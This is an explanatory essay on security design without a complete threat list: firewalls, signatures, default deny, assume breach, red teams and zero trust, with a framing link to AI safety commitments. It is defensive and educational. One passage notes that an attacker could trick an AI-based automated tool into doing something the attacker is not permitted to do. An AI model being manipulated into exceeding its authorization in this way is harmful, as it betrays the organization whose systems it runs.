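# Assume breach, zero trust and resilience: security without a complete list of threats, and what it offers AI safety

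## Perimeters, lists of threats and what lists leave out

Computer security protects computers, networks and their data from people who would read, alter or disable them without permission. As companies joined the internet in the 1990s, they came to rely on a guarded boundary between their own machines and everyone else's, and on software that checked files and traffic against lists of known attacks. Attackers got past both often enough that engineers began to design for intruders who are already inside. AI safety has since run into a related difficulty, because developers of the most capable AI models mostly attach their safeguards to dangers named in advance. Whether the newer security designs can help there depends first on how boundaries and lists fail.

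### The office and its firewall

An accounting firm might have forty desktop computers and a file server, wired together in one building and connected to the internet by a single cable. On that cable the firm installs a firewall, a device that checks each connection and passes or drops it according to written rules. The rules let mail in to the mail server, let staff open web pages, and block outside connections to the file server. In this arrangement, called perimeter defence, the firm guards the boundary of its network and trusts what is inside it. The file server sends a client's tax return to any desktop that requests it, because the request comes from inside the building.

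Marcus Ranum (1992), in *A Network Firewall*, described a firewall as a secure gateway between a private network and the internet, meant to keep out "miscreants and unwelcome visitors". The case for a single strong gate was largely practical. An article in Business Communications Review (1994) granted that securing every desktop computer would give the ultimate protection, but dismissed the idea as impractical. Bill Cheswick's *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (1990) illustrates the difficulty. Around 1988, a sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. A company that cannot get 300 machines repaired can still look after one gateway. Cheswick acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement, calling it "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center".

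The soft centre matters because attackers who break in can spread from the first compromised machine or account to others, which is called lateral movement. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that nothing hinders this movement once attackers breach the perimeter. They compare the trusted inside to an airport terminal, where passengers mill about after clearing one checkpoint and everyone is considered safe.

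Meanwhile, computers and files were moving outside the perimeter. If one of the accountants starts working from home, her laptop is outside the firewall, on a network the firm does not control. If the firm then moves its files to a cloud service, which stores them on another company's computers, the tax returns are outside as well. Rose and colleagues write that a large enterprise no longer has a single, easily identified perimeter, and that its firewalls cannot protect remote workers or cloud services. Their answer is zero trust, which grants each request based on identity, condition and policy, and never on network location alone.

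Stolen passwords do a different kind of damage, because an intruder with a valid password logs in as an employee, over a connection that the firewall's rules allow. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that brokers package stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Having bought access, the gangs can concentrate on what they do once inside. However, passwords are no longer the most common way in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that attackers began by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%. A firewall is weak protection against either method. It has to let strangers reach the mail server, which means they can also reach any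 flaw in that server.

### Threat models and signatures

A threat model is a defender's written account of who might attack, how, and what they want. The accounting firm's might fill a page: criminals who want a ransom and will get in with a deceptive email or a bought password; a dismissed employee who wants the client list; a thief who wants a laptop. Verizon sorts its cases similarly, recording the actor behind each incident and the action taken. It groups actions into seven broad categories (malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental), with finer varieties beneath each. The firm uses its page to decide how to spend its security budget. If the page omits foreign intelligence services, the firm will buy nothing that could stop one, and that may well be the right decision for a firm with forty desktops.

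Signature-based detection automates the search for some of the threats on such a list. An analyst obtains a sample of a virus and looks for a signature, which is a feature that the virus has and harmless programs lack, such as a particular sequence of bytes or a pattern in the traffic it sends. The antivirus company adds the signature to a database, its customers' computers download the update, and a scanner compares every file with every entry and blocks whatever matches. The method is fast, raises few false alarms, and identifies exactly which threat it found. But someone must catch a sample before anyone can write the signature, and an attacker who changes the bytes that the scanner looks for may get through until the next update.

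Lists of this kind are also hard to keep up to date. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST maintains, is a public catalogue of known software flaws. It lists weaknesses rather than attacks, but keeping it current poses the same problem. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). In 2025 its staff added severity scores, product lists and other details to nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) that "our ability to keep up is just not there". Since 15 April 2026, staff have added these details promptly only for entries that meet priority criteria, which NIST concedes may not catch every high-impact flaw.

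A large share of the danger, though, comes from listed threats that organizations have not acted on, so it would be a mistake to blame most breaches on what the lists omit. The US government keeps a much shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Even malware written with the help of AI is mostly familiar. Fewer than 2.5% of Verizon's observations of it involved techniques with one known earlier example or none. Designs that work without a complete list have to prove useful under these conditions, and part of their appeal is that they may also limit the harm from listed flaws that a firm has been slow to fix.

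### Banned programs and permitted programs

The best-known attack on lists of threats is Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first dumb idea is "default permit", which means allowing everything that isn't explicitly forbidden, and the second is "enumerating badness", which means listing every known bad thing in order to detect or block it. By his count, a typical antivirus package of the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. He argued that a list of those 30 would be enough, so there was no need to maintain a list of viruses that attackers lengthen every month.

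The opposite policy, default deny, refuses everything that isn't expressly permitted. For software, this means using what *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) calls an application whitelist, a list of the applications and components that an organization authorizes for use. Suppose the accounting firm's receptionist needs a mail program, a browser, a calendar and a word processor. The firm can set up her computer with a list of banned programs or with a list that allows only those four.

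| Program that tries to run | With a list of banned programs | With a list of permitted programs |
|---|---|---|
| The word processor | Runs | Runs |
| A virus catalogued last year | Blocked | Blocked |
| A virus written this morning | Runs | Blocked |
| A useful tool bought this morning | Runs | Blocked until someone adds it |

The lists differ only in how they treat programs that nobody has yet considered. A banned list lets them run, including the new virus, while a permitted list blocks them. The permitted list therefore protects the firm from a virus it doesn't know exists, but it also causes delays and complaints whenever someone needs a new tool.

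The same choice arises wherever a system has to accept or refuse something. Ranum recalls that early network managers set their firewalls to block three risky services and let in everything else. He also describes an online banking project whose owners wanted to divert known attacks away from their website. He persuaded them to list every correctly formed request the site should receive and divert all others to a locked-down server. He reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well", though this is one consultant's recollection of one site, with nothing to compare it to.

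Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program they relied on. He asked how someone could be chief technology officer with no idea what the technology was doing. That only partly answers them, because he allows that the officer needs just a vague idea of what is running, while a list that blocks whatever it omits has to be exact. His comparison of 30 programs with 75,000 viruses also overstates his case, since the programs are those on one man's computer and the viruses are those of the whole world. A company with many departments runs far more than 30 programs, and every software update changes some of them. The permitted list would probably still be much shorter than the list of viruses, but it fails when a permitted program does the harm, as when the receptionist's word processor opens a document with malicious instructions inside it.

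### What "unlisted" can mean

An unlisted threat is one not on any list the defender made beforehand. People use the term loosely for at least three situations that call for different remedies.

The mildest omission is a new route within a known category. The accounting firm has deceptive email in its threat model, so it filters its mail and trains its staff. Then a man telephones the front desk, says he is a partner locked out of his account, and talks the receptionist into giving him a new password. Verizon found that in simulated attacks the median success rate by voice and text message was 40% higher than by email, so leaving out the telephone matters. The omission is fairly easy to repair. If the firm rewrites the entry as "someone may trick staff into handing over access" and requires a call back to a known number before any reset, it has covered the telephone and probably whatever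 channel attackers use next.

A wholly new category of threat is rarer, and any example is open to dispute, but the Internet worm of November 1988 is a fair candidate. It was a program that copied itself from machine to machine without human guidance, through sendmail, which handled mail, and fingerd, which answered queries about users. A defender who thought of attackers as people at keyboards guessing passwords would not have had it on a list. AT&T's gateway resisted it anyway. According to Cheswick, a colleague had rejected sendmail as too complicated and dangerous, and the staff had removed the finger server along with other services they did not need. These choices limited what outsiders could do on the machine, which kept the worm out even though nobody had anticipated it. The staff were also lucky, because the company had a second, unguarded link to the outside, and the machines at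 its far end went down before the worm could cross.

Cheswick's gateway is also an example of known elements in combination. Its rules let it open mail connections to machines inside the company and let those machines open connections back to it. Both permissions were reasonable and used every day. But Cheswick realized that if the worm had infected the gateway, it could have used the mail connection to reach an inside machine, then had that machine connect back out to complete the infection, all without breaking a rule. Such paths are hard to list because there are so many. A network that permits 50 actions allows 2,450 ordered pairs of them and about 5.5 million ordered sequences of four, nearly all harmless.

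Default deny helps least here, because every step is already on the permitted list. Shortening the list to 25 actions does help, because it reduces the number of four-action sequences to about 304,000, roughly an eighteenth as many. Some evidence suggests that intruders do work with ordinary permissions. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards, reports that 83% of incidents in which an intruder gained extra privileges involved no exploited software flaw. Attackers often relied instead on misconfigured systems, excessive permissions and abused credentials. The figure does not show how many of those paths a careful defender could have listed.

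The threats in the three examples were unlisted at the time, but none was unforeseeable in principle. Any confidence trickster could have warned the firm about the telephone. Programmers had run self-copying programs on laboratory networks years before 1988. Cheswick found the path through his gateway by thinking about its rules. A threat can be missing from a list because nobody looked, because someone looked and thought it unlikely, or because there were too many candidates to check. Spending longer on the threat model would fix only some of these omissions. A defender can also foresee a harm without foreseeing the method. Cheswick stored nothing vital or secret on the replacement gateway because he assumed that it "may be defeated in unforeseen ways".

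Several leading AI developers have adopted if-then commitments, a kind of safety promise that resembles a list of threats. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. The developer must first choose the capability that triggers the promise, such as the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so someone must already have thought of the hazard. A model without the named capability goes ahead unaffected, which in a firewall would be called default permit. Karnofsky counts this as an advantage. He grants that risks "no one has thought of yet" may prove more important than those now under study. But he replies that many hazards call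 for the same safeguards, such as strong security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so precautions against a named danger may plausibly work against an unnamed one too.

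## Assume breach: planning as if an attacker is already inside

To assume breach is to design and operate a system as if an attacker already controls part of it. Cheswick did this on a small scale when he kept vital files off his gateway. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, has since published instructions for this approach. Its *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) tells defenders to assume that an adversary "already has presence within the environment". They should refuse requests by default, scrutinize every user and device, and record network traffic and changes to settings so they can search for an intruder.

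At the accounting firm, the administrator might suppose that a criminal took control of the receptionist's computer this morning. She works out which files he could open, who would notice, and how the firm would go on preparing tax returns. She doesn't have to know whether he got in by telephone, with a new virus or by some route nobody has thought of, so the assumption is useful against unlisted threats. She still needs a list of the firm's own machines and accounts, which is much shorter than a list of possible attacks but can also have gaps, such as a forgotten laptop.

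### From survivable systems to red teams

After the worm of 1988, the US government set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to help organizations respond to attacks. In 1997 Robert Ellison and his colleagues there published *Survivable Network Systems*. They argued that hardening could not make a system connected to the internet invulnerable, because nobody controls that network or knows everything attached to it, so engineers should plan for successful attacks. *A Case Study in Survivable Network System Analysis* (Ellison, Linger and colleagues, 1998) defines survivability as a system's capability to fulfil its mission, in time, despite attacks, failures or accidents. Its method identifies which components are essential to the mission and which an intruder could compromise. Any component in both groups is a soft spot, and the engineers look for ways to resist an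 attack on it, recognize one and recover. The analysts choose which intrusions to consider, so the method still depends partly on which attacks they think of.

The NSA publicly took a similar position on 16 December 2010. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," said Debora Plunkett, who led its work on protecting national security information, according to Fox News. She added that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. eWeek called this "old advice", which is fair given the work at CERT, but the NSA rarely discussed its own networks so openly.

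Microsoft turned the assumption into a routine exercise. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced an "Assume Breach strategy" for its cloud services, in which a red team of its own staff plays the attacker. Microsoft says it adopted the strategy because its staff had seen many other organizations suffer breaches despite every effort to prevent them, not because of a break-in at the company.

The red team attacks the live systems that run Microsoft's services, using real attackers' methods, though it does not deliberately target customers' data. The engineers who run those systems get no warning. A separate blue team has to find traces of the attack, alert the engineers, work out how far the attackers have got, evict them and repair the damage, without knowing at the outset whether the intruders are colleagues. Afterwards the two teams tell each other everything. Microsoft also runs a tool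 that repeats a catalogue of attacks to check that the alarms still respond. Unlike a human red team, which may improvise, the tool can test only for attacks in its catalogue. In its account, Microsoft does not report how often or how quickly the blue team catches the red team, so the account is evidence that Microsoft takes the practice seriously, but not that the practice succeeds.

### Why at least one compromise is likely

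Part of the case for assuming breach is arithmetic. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of taking over any given account in a year, and that the accounts are independent, meaning that the loss of one makes the loss of another no more or less likely. Each account escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore:

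1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of the company's 10,000 accounts has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 99.995%. Making every account ten times safer lowers that only to 63%. To get it below 1%, the company would have to reduce the risk to about one in a million per account. The accounting firm, with only 40 accounts at 0.1% each, has a 3.9% chance of losing at least one in a year, but that figure leaves out intruders who get in through software flaws.

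Real accounts are not independent, because employees reuse passwords and receive the same deceptive emails, and a flaw in one login service exposes everyone who uses it. Suppose each of the 10,000 accounts still has a 0.1% risk, but an attacker compromises them in groups of 100, getting either a whole group or none of it. The chance of at least one compromise drops to 9.5%, but the company loses 100 accounts each time. If all the accounts are in a single group, the chance is 0.1% and the company loses all 10,000. The average loss is ten accounts a year in all three cases.

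The near certainty of a compromise therefore depends on assuming independence, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. Correlation makes losses rarer but larger, so companies still have reason to plan for a breach. A company facing rare, large losses may need the plan more, because it will have had no minor break-ins to practise on.

### What a breach costs

One stolen account may lead to nothing or to ruin, so a defender also needs a way to estimate the harm. A simple formula is enough for comparing defences:

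Expected loss = (chance of entry × harm per hour within reach × hours until containment) + recovery cost + irreversible harm

Harm per hour within reach is the damage an intruder can do in an hour with the access he has. It depends on the blast radius, which is everything that can be harmed once a given part is compromised. Hours are counted until containment, when the intruder can do no more damage. Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo, such as when a criminal publishes a client's tax return. The last two terms are yearly averages that include years without a break-in, so they also fall when break-ins become rarer.

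| Term | Controls that reduce it |
|---|---|
| Chance of entry | Fixing software flaws; firewalls; requiring more than a password to log in |
| Harm per hour within reach | Least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires; dividing the network into sections |
| Hours until containment | Monitoring; a practised response |
| Recovery cost | Clean backups; spare machines |
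| Irreversible harm | Keeping secrets off the network; deleting those no longer needed |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the accounting firm has a 20% chance of a break-in each year. A break-in would cost $500 an hour for 240 hours, plus $50,000 in repairs and $100,000 in irreversible harm to clients. The expected loss is $24,000 + $10,000 + $20,000, or $54,000 a year. Halving the chance of a break-in would halve the expected loss to $27,000. Halving the hours would save only $12,000 if the thief copies the tax returns in the first hour, because the firm would still detect him too late to prevent the harm to clients.

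Assume-breach controls mainly limit how far an intruder can reach and how long he can operate before defenders respond. In one of the NSA's examples, an intruder takes over an employee's device, but network divisions and limited permissions restrict what he can access, and monitoring looks for unusual behaviour. The NSA concludes that "damage is limited" and that the time to detect and respond falls greatly. Its examples illustrate how a mature system should behave and are not based on measurements.

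The formula also simplifies by treating harm as constant over time. An intruder may explore quietly for three weeks, gaining access to more of the network as he goes, and then lock every file in an hour. Early detection can therefore prevent more harm than the formula implies.

The time term is harder to reduce when attackers are fast. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco argues that attackers using AI can finish in minutes, before a human analyst has read the alert. He recommends automated responses that people have approved in advance, plus limits on an attacker's reach that work even when the response is late. The article is an opinion piece on the website of Splunk, which sells security monitoring, and it gives no data on how common such attacks are. His reasoning still applies to any fast attack, because an alert that arrives after the damage is done cannot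 reduce it.

### A premise for planning, and what it leaves to prevention

A planner can assume breach when designing a network and still believe that a breach this year is unlikely. When the accounting firm's administrator compares two designs for its network, she sets the chance of a break-in to 100% and asks which design would leave less damage. When she decides how much to spend, she has to go back to the 20% chance. A break-in would cost $270,000 on the figures above, and if she treated it as certain, she would budget for five times the loss she expects.

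Officials have not always distinguished the advice to plan for intruders from the claim that intruders are already inside. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, told the same 2010 forum that outside inspectors had found no major computer system free of intruders. Further inspections could refute that claim, and McConnell by then ran the intelligence business of a consultancy. Plunkett's advice to build for intruders could be right even if McConnell was wrong. The NSA has since written that the model assumes a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", which reads as a prediction and is probably too strong for a firm with 40 desktops. *Operating on a Compromised Network*, the NSA's July 2014 guidance for people who have to keep using a network while they repair it, gives a better justification. Under it, administrators should treat the network as compromised even after they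 have removed every infection they can find, "because of what is not known".

Defenders who assume breach still try to keep attackers out. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* recommends continuing everything that makes entry harder while assuming that a breach has already happened or is imminent. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) likewise presents the approach as an addition to perimeter defences.

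They do compete for money, though. *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) suggests that companies consider moving resources from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to them. Curtis Dukes, then a senior NSA official, argued for prevention after intruders stole the records of millions of US federal employees in 2015. In remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, he said that spending a tenth of the clean-up cost on good security at the start would have left the government much better prepared. He made this estimate in hindsight, but the formula supports his general point, because prevention reduces every term, including the irreversible harm that a quick response may miss. Organizations that have left most known, exploited flaws unfixed, like those Verizon found, may still gain more from fixing them than from a red team.

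### If the monitoring system may be compromised

Suppose the accounting firm buys a server that collects records from every machine and warns the administrator about odd behaviour. An intruder who controls that server can delete the evidence, and the administrator will get no warning. She could buy a second server to monitor the first, but the second would need monitoring too. Plunkett's version of the assumption leads to this regress, since she wanted defenders to assume "that all the components of our system are not safe". Taken literally, that would rule out trusting the alarms, the backups or the telephone used to call for help, leaving defenders with nothing they could rely on in a plan.

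The assumption is workable if it means that any part may be hostile, rather than every part at once. The administrator asks of each machine in turn whether the firm could use the others to detect and survive its compromise. For the monitoring server, she might have every desktop send a copy of its records to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of taking over each of the two machines, he gets both 1% of the time. But if one password opens both, he gets both nearly 10% of the time, and the extra machine adds very little protection.

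The NSA's 2014 guidance accepts that defenders can't distrust everything. It says that "some critical network assets must be trusted even on a compromised network," and advises replacing or repairing these early, even if nobody suspects they are compromised. Staff should discuss the intrusion by telephone or fax on a separate network, in case the intruder is reading their email. They should rebuild machines in an isolated laboratory from a fresh master copy, because the backups may be infected. Administrators should mark any backup made between the infection and its discovery as high risk, and recover data from it only on an isolated network. This last rule has a weakness, because they may have to date the infection from records that the intruder could have altered. If they can't trust the date, they have to suspect older backups as well.

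In practice, defenders trust a few things that they keep separate, check closely and can replace. They can still choose badly, since an attacker who corrupted the master copy would infect every machine built from it. The regress objection is therefore correct that assuming breach never yields a system free of trust. But defenders can make an attacker control several unrelated things at once, and they can stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than the loss it would prevent.

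### Cost and complacency

Critics can also object that assuming breach takes a lot of work. After Plunkett's remarks, an analyst at the security research firm Securosis found the planning and reorganization involved "mind-boggling". The US military's zero trust programme, which takes assume breach as a principle, has 152 activities, and the NSA counts 91 of them towards the programme's initial target. Caution can also do harm, and the 2014 guidance warns that over-reacting to an incident could disable functions that lives depend on.

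However, much of the work is worth doing anyway. The NSA lists 33 measures for operating a compromised network, and 21 of them are wholly or partly standard practice that it recommends at all times, such as installing software updates and restricting administrators' accounts. An organization can also start with its most valuable data and add controls gradually. This helps the small firm somewhat, though 21 standard measures are a lot for one administrator.

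Complacency may be harder to prevent. An executive who believes that intruders will get in regardless can use that belief to excuse neglecting the flaws that let them in. The assumption is meant to guide system design, and it doesn't justify this neglect, because fixing flaws still lowers the expected loss by making a break-in less likely. Executives may not understand it that way, though.

The NSA warns that administrators can also become fatigued by refusing requests all day and treating every day as the day of an attack, and that the benefits shrink or disappear if they relax. Microsoft's unannounced attacks are a partial remedy because they give the blue team something real to find, but few organizations can employ full-time attackers. The accounting firm could run a smaller test. Once a quarter, the administrator could take the file server offline, warning only the partners, and time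 how long the staff need to get back to work from the backups.

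## Zero trust: judging each request instead of trusting a location

If an intruder may already control the receptionist's computer, the accounting firm's file server shouldn't send out a tax return just because the request comes from inside the building. Under zero trust, a partner working at her desk has to pass the same identity, device and policy checks as a partner working from a hotel.

### From the Jericho Forum to Google

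Early advocates were at least as worried about the cost of perimeters as about intruders. *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005) set out the views of the Jericho Forum, a group with contributors from Airbus, BP, Rolls-Royce and Royal Mail. Large organizations were outsourcing work, trading online and sharing sensitive files with partners, and extending private networks to cover all this was becoming too expensive. Bleech argued that existing security products relied on the outdated assumptions that an organization owns and controls the equipment it uses and that every user belongs to an organization. The forum proposed "de-perimeterisation", which meant redesigning the boundaries between an organization's own systems and the open networks, companies and people it connects to. It hoped to achieve this in three to five years.

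The name "zero trust" comes from John Kindervag's *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), a report for the research company Forrester (ISC2, *15 Years of Zero Trust*, 2025). Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum but put more weight on crime, especially by insiders. His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker with access to client passwords at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. A criminal gang offered him $60 for each credit report. He programmed a laptop to download the reports automatically, and the thefts continued until 2002, although he had left his job in 2000. The gang stole about 30,000 identities. The credit bureaus never noticed, and one of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, uncovered the scheme when it reviewed its bills.

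Kindervag drew three rules from such cases: organizations should secure access to every resource wherever a request comes from, enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic, including traffic inside the building. He also argued that network staff should stop trusting packets, the small units in which data travels, "as if they were people".

The Cummings case is a harder test of these rules than Kindervag suggests. The gang had valid passwords, so a system that checked only passwords would have admitted the gang's laptop from anywhere. The credit bureaus could have refused it only if they knew which devices belonged to which client, or noticed that one client's requests had changed. Kindervag wrote that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable", because anyone can type a password they have bought, guessed or extorted. Later designs therefore also check the device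 and recent behaviour, though they still start from identity.

Google applied similar ideas to its own staff in a project called BeyondCorp. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page apparently from outside the company, links the project's origin to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) announced that Google was removing the need for a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. A second article under that title, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), explains that Google treats its internal network as completely untrusted, like any outside network. An employee's access depends on the device, its condition and its user, and Google sorts applications into tiers that require different levels of assurance.

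### The tenets and the three components

In the guide that NIST published in 2020, Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". They list seven tenets, which they treat as an ideal that an organization may not fully reach:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
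2. The organization secures all communication, whichever network it crosses.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs.
4. Its policy takes account of current facts about the user, the program and the device, and may also consider behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day.
5. It monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them automatically.
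6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps reassessing both while the session lasts.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

The tenets don't apply to a public web page that anyone may read anonymously, since an organization can't set conditions for strangers' devices.

Three components put the tenets into effect. The policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource, where it opens, monitors and closes connections. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out that decision by instructing the enforcement point and issuing any temporary credential the session needs. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, a review by an analyst firm, objects that separating the engine from the administrator adds no value and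 can cause confusion. Rose and colleagues accept that some products combine the two. The separation still helps to explain failures, because an attacker could corrupt either the decision or the instruction that follows it.

### One request for a payroll record

Suppose the accounting firm's payroll clerk is working from home and wants to open a colleague's payroll record. The firm has installed a program, called an agent, on her laptop and a gateway in front of the payroll database. Together they are the enforcement point.

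1. The agent intercepts her request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine looks up her account and finds that her job includes payroll. It confirms that she logged in with both a password and a code from her phone, as the firm requires for these records.
3. It compares the laptop with the firm's device records. The firm owns the laptop, its software is up to date, and it has no unapproved programs. The engine also considers whether a request from her home at ten in the morning fits her usual work, and whether any outside warning service has reported something suspicious about her connection.
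4. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a temporary key, and they open an encrypted channel to the payroll database and to nothing else.
5. Forty minutes later, the firm's monitoring software finds an unapproved program on the laptop. The engine withdraws its approval, the administrator tells the gateway to close the channel, and the clerk loses access until someone has examined the machine.

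The cut-off in the last step does not protect any records that the unapproved program has already copied, and its timing depends on how quickly the monitoring software finds the program.

### How the engine weighs what it knows

Rose and colleagues call the engine's procedure for reaching a decision the trust algorithm. In its simplest form, it is a list of criteria that a request must meet in full. The alternative is a score, which lets the engine respond to mild doubts, for example by allowing the clerk to read a record but not change it. Suppose the firm rates identity, device and behaviour from 0 to 1 and combines them with weights of its own choosing:

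Score = 0.5 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.2 × behaviour

If the payroll database requires a score of 0.75, a request from a laptop that fails its check outright can score at most 0.7, and the engine refuses it. But an intruder with the clerk's login and her healthy laptop scores at least 0.8, so he gets in however strangely he behaves. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would exclude the strangest behaviour, but it would also refuse the clerk whenever her behaviour score fell below 0.25, perhaps in the week when she prepares the annual bonuses. With a list of criteria instead of a combined score, a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another.

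The algorithm can also judge each request alone or consider the user's recent history. Judging each alone is faster, but an intruder who stays within the user's permissions may go undetected. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. An algorithm that tracks her history could send an alert if she opened more than 100.

That limit slows a thief but may not stop him. If the employee opens 30 records a day, a thief sharing her account can open another 70 without triggering the alert. Copying 10,000 records would then take him 143 working days, or about seven months, instead of an afternoon. In the expected-loss formula, the limit reduces the harm per hour within reach. The firm benefits only if it finds him during those seven months.

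### What the policy needs to know

The accounting firm's policy might let the payroll clerk open payroll records from a healthy company laptop. Under default deny, the engine refuses everyone else, including an intruder using the receptionist's account, however he took it over. The firm can therefore write the rule without knowing how the next attack will work.

Lists of attacks are still useful. Warnings about new malware and software flaws are one input to the trust algorithm, and Rose and colleagues advise organizations to block addresses that attackers are known to control, even during a trial run. But the engine could still evaluate the clerk's request without those warnings, using her job, her login and her laptop, whereas it couldn't do so without the firm's records of staff and devices.

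The firm therefore has to know its own systems and work in some detail. Rose and colleagues tell organizations to survey their users, devices, data flows and ways of working before they install anything. They concede that a complete list of devices may be impossible. A particular problem is "shadow IT", equipment and services that belong to an organization but aren't managed like the rest. A partner's forgotten backup drive would count, as would a spreadsheet service that one team signed up for without telling anyone.

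When this knowledge is incomplete, the engine will usually refuse legitimate work. Such errors are annoying but easy to find, because the people they affect complain. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* describes what the company needed to keep its employees working as it moved away from its VPN, the private connection that remote staff use to enter a company network. Google provided local and remote help desks, tools to work out why the system had refused someone, and self-help instructions, and it ran a publicity campaign. A firm with one administrator could provide much less support.

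Policies that grant too much access are harder to find than those that grant too little, because users don't complain about being able to open too many files. Rose and colleagues warn that a first set of policies may give users privileges they don't need. They suggest running a new system in a reporting-only mode, in which it grants most requests and records what people do, so that administrators can learn what normal work looks like. This advice is in some tension with assuming breach. If an intruder is already using the clerk's account when the recording starts, the firm may record his habits as part of her normal work. An administrator could reduce that risk by also asking the clerk what she does.

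### Corrupted engines, stolen logins and dishonest staff

A firm that sends every request through one policy engine gives attackers a valuable target. Rose and colleagues warn that anyone who can change the engine's rules could make unapproved changes, or make a mistake that stops people working. If the policy administrator, the component that opens connections, were compromised, it could open ones the engine would never have approved. Even an intruder who can only read the policies learns which accounts can reach the data he wants. Rose and colleagues suggest configuring and monitoring these components carefully, logging every change for later audit, and restricting access to a few dedicated administrator accounts.

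The engine can also do harm by being unavailable. If an attacker floods it with traffic, or the cloud company that runs it has an outage, nobody can open anything. Running copies of the enforcement system in several places makes this less likely but gives the organization more machines to protect. The organization also has to decide in advance what happens to requests while the engine is down. A hospital that refuses every request during an outage may keep a doctor from a patient's allergy records, while one that allows every request gives intruders a reason to cause outages.

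Stolen credentials also remain useful, though they give access to less. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on accounts with access to what they want, such as those of administrators or people who handle payments. Requiring a second proof of identity makes these accounts harder to take over, but someone who has both the login and the company laptop of a human resources employee may still get into the employee database. Software accounts may be easier to exploit, because the automated tools that help run the system sometimes authenticate with a single stored key. Rose and colleagues suggest that an attacker could trick such a tool, including one based on AI, into doing something the attacker isn't allowed to do.

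Zero trust offers the least protection against people who misuse access they are supposed to have. One of Kindervag's own examples is Cynthia Whitehead, a branch manager at the staffing company Randstad, who had access to personnel records and the payroll system. She reactivated more than a dozen former employees in the records, falsely recorded them as working, and collected their pay, taking about $300,000 over three years.

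Kindervag uses the case to argue, correctly, that companies trust insiders too readily. But a policy engine would probably have approved most of what Whitehead did, because she was a manager with access to payroll who was using it to arrange wages. The thefts averaged a little over $8,000 a month, so they might not have looked unusual either. Her entries were fraudulent because the people weren't working, and no check on her login or laptop could have revealed that. Requiring a second manager to approve each reactivation, or telephoning the client, would have had a better chance of exposing the fraud. Such rules depend on someone recognizing that payroll staff might invent employees, so they bring back part of the threat model that zero trust otherwise makes less important.

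### Adoption and its effect on harm

There is good evidence that organizations can build zero trust systems and that people can work with them. Google's page about BeyondCorp, *A new approach to enterprise security*, reports that most Google employees use the system every day. Google is one company with unusually large engineering resources, describing its own project, so a small firm can learn little about cost from its success.

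Rose and colleagues surveyed the market for their 2020 guide and concluded that the available products weren't mature enough for widespread adoption, and that no single supplier offered everything an organization would need. NIST has since shown that buyers can combine existing products. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built in laboratories with 24 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Palo Alto Networks. The team demonstrated eight groups of tasks on them, such as discovering the devices on a network, handling guests who have no account, and letting one program request data from another.

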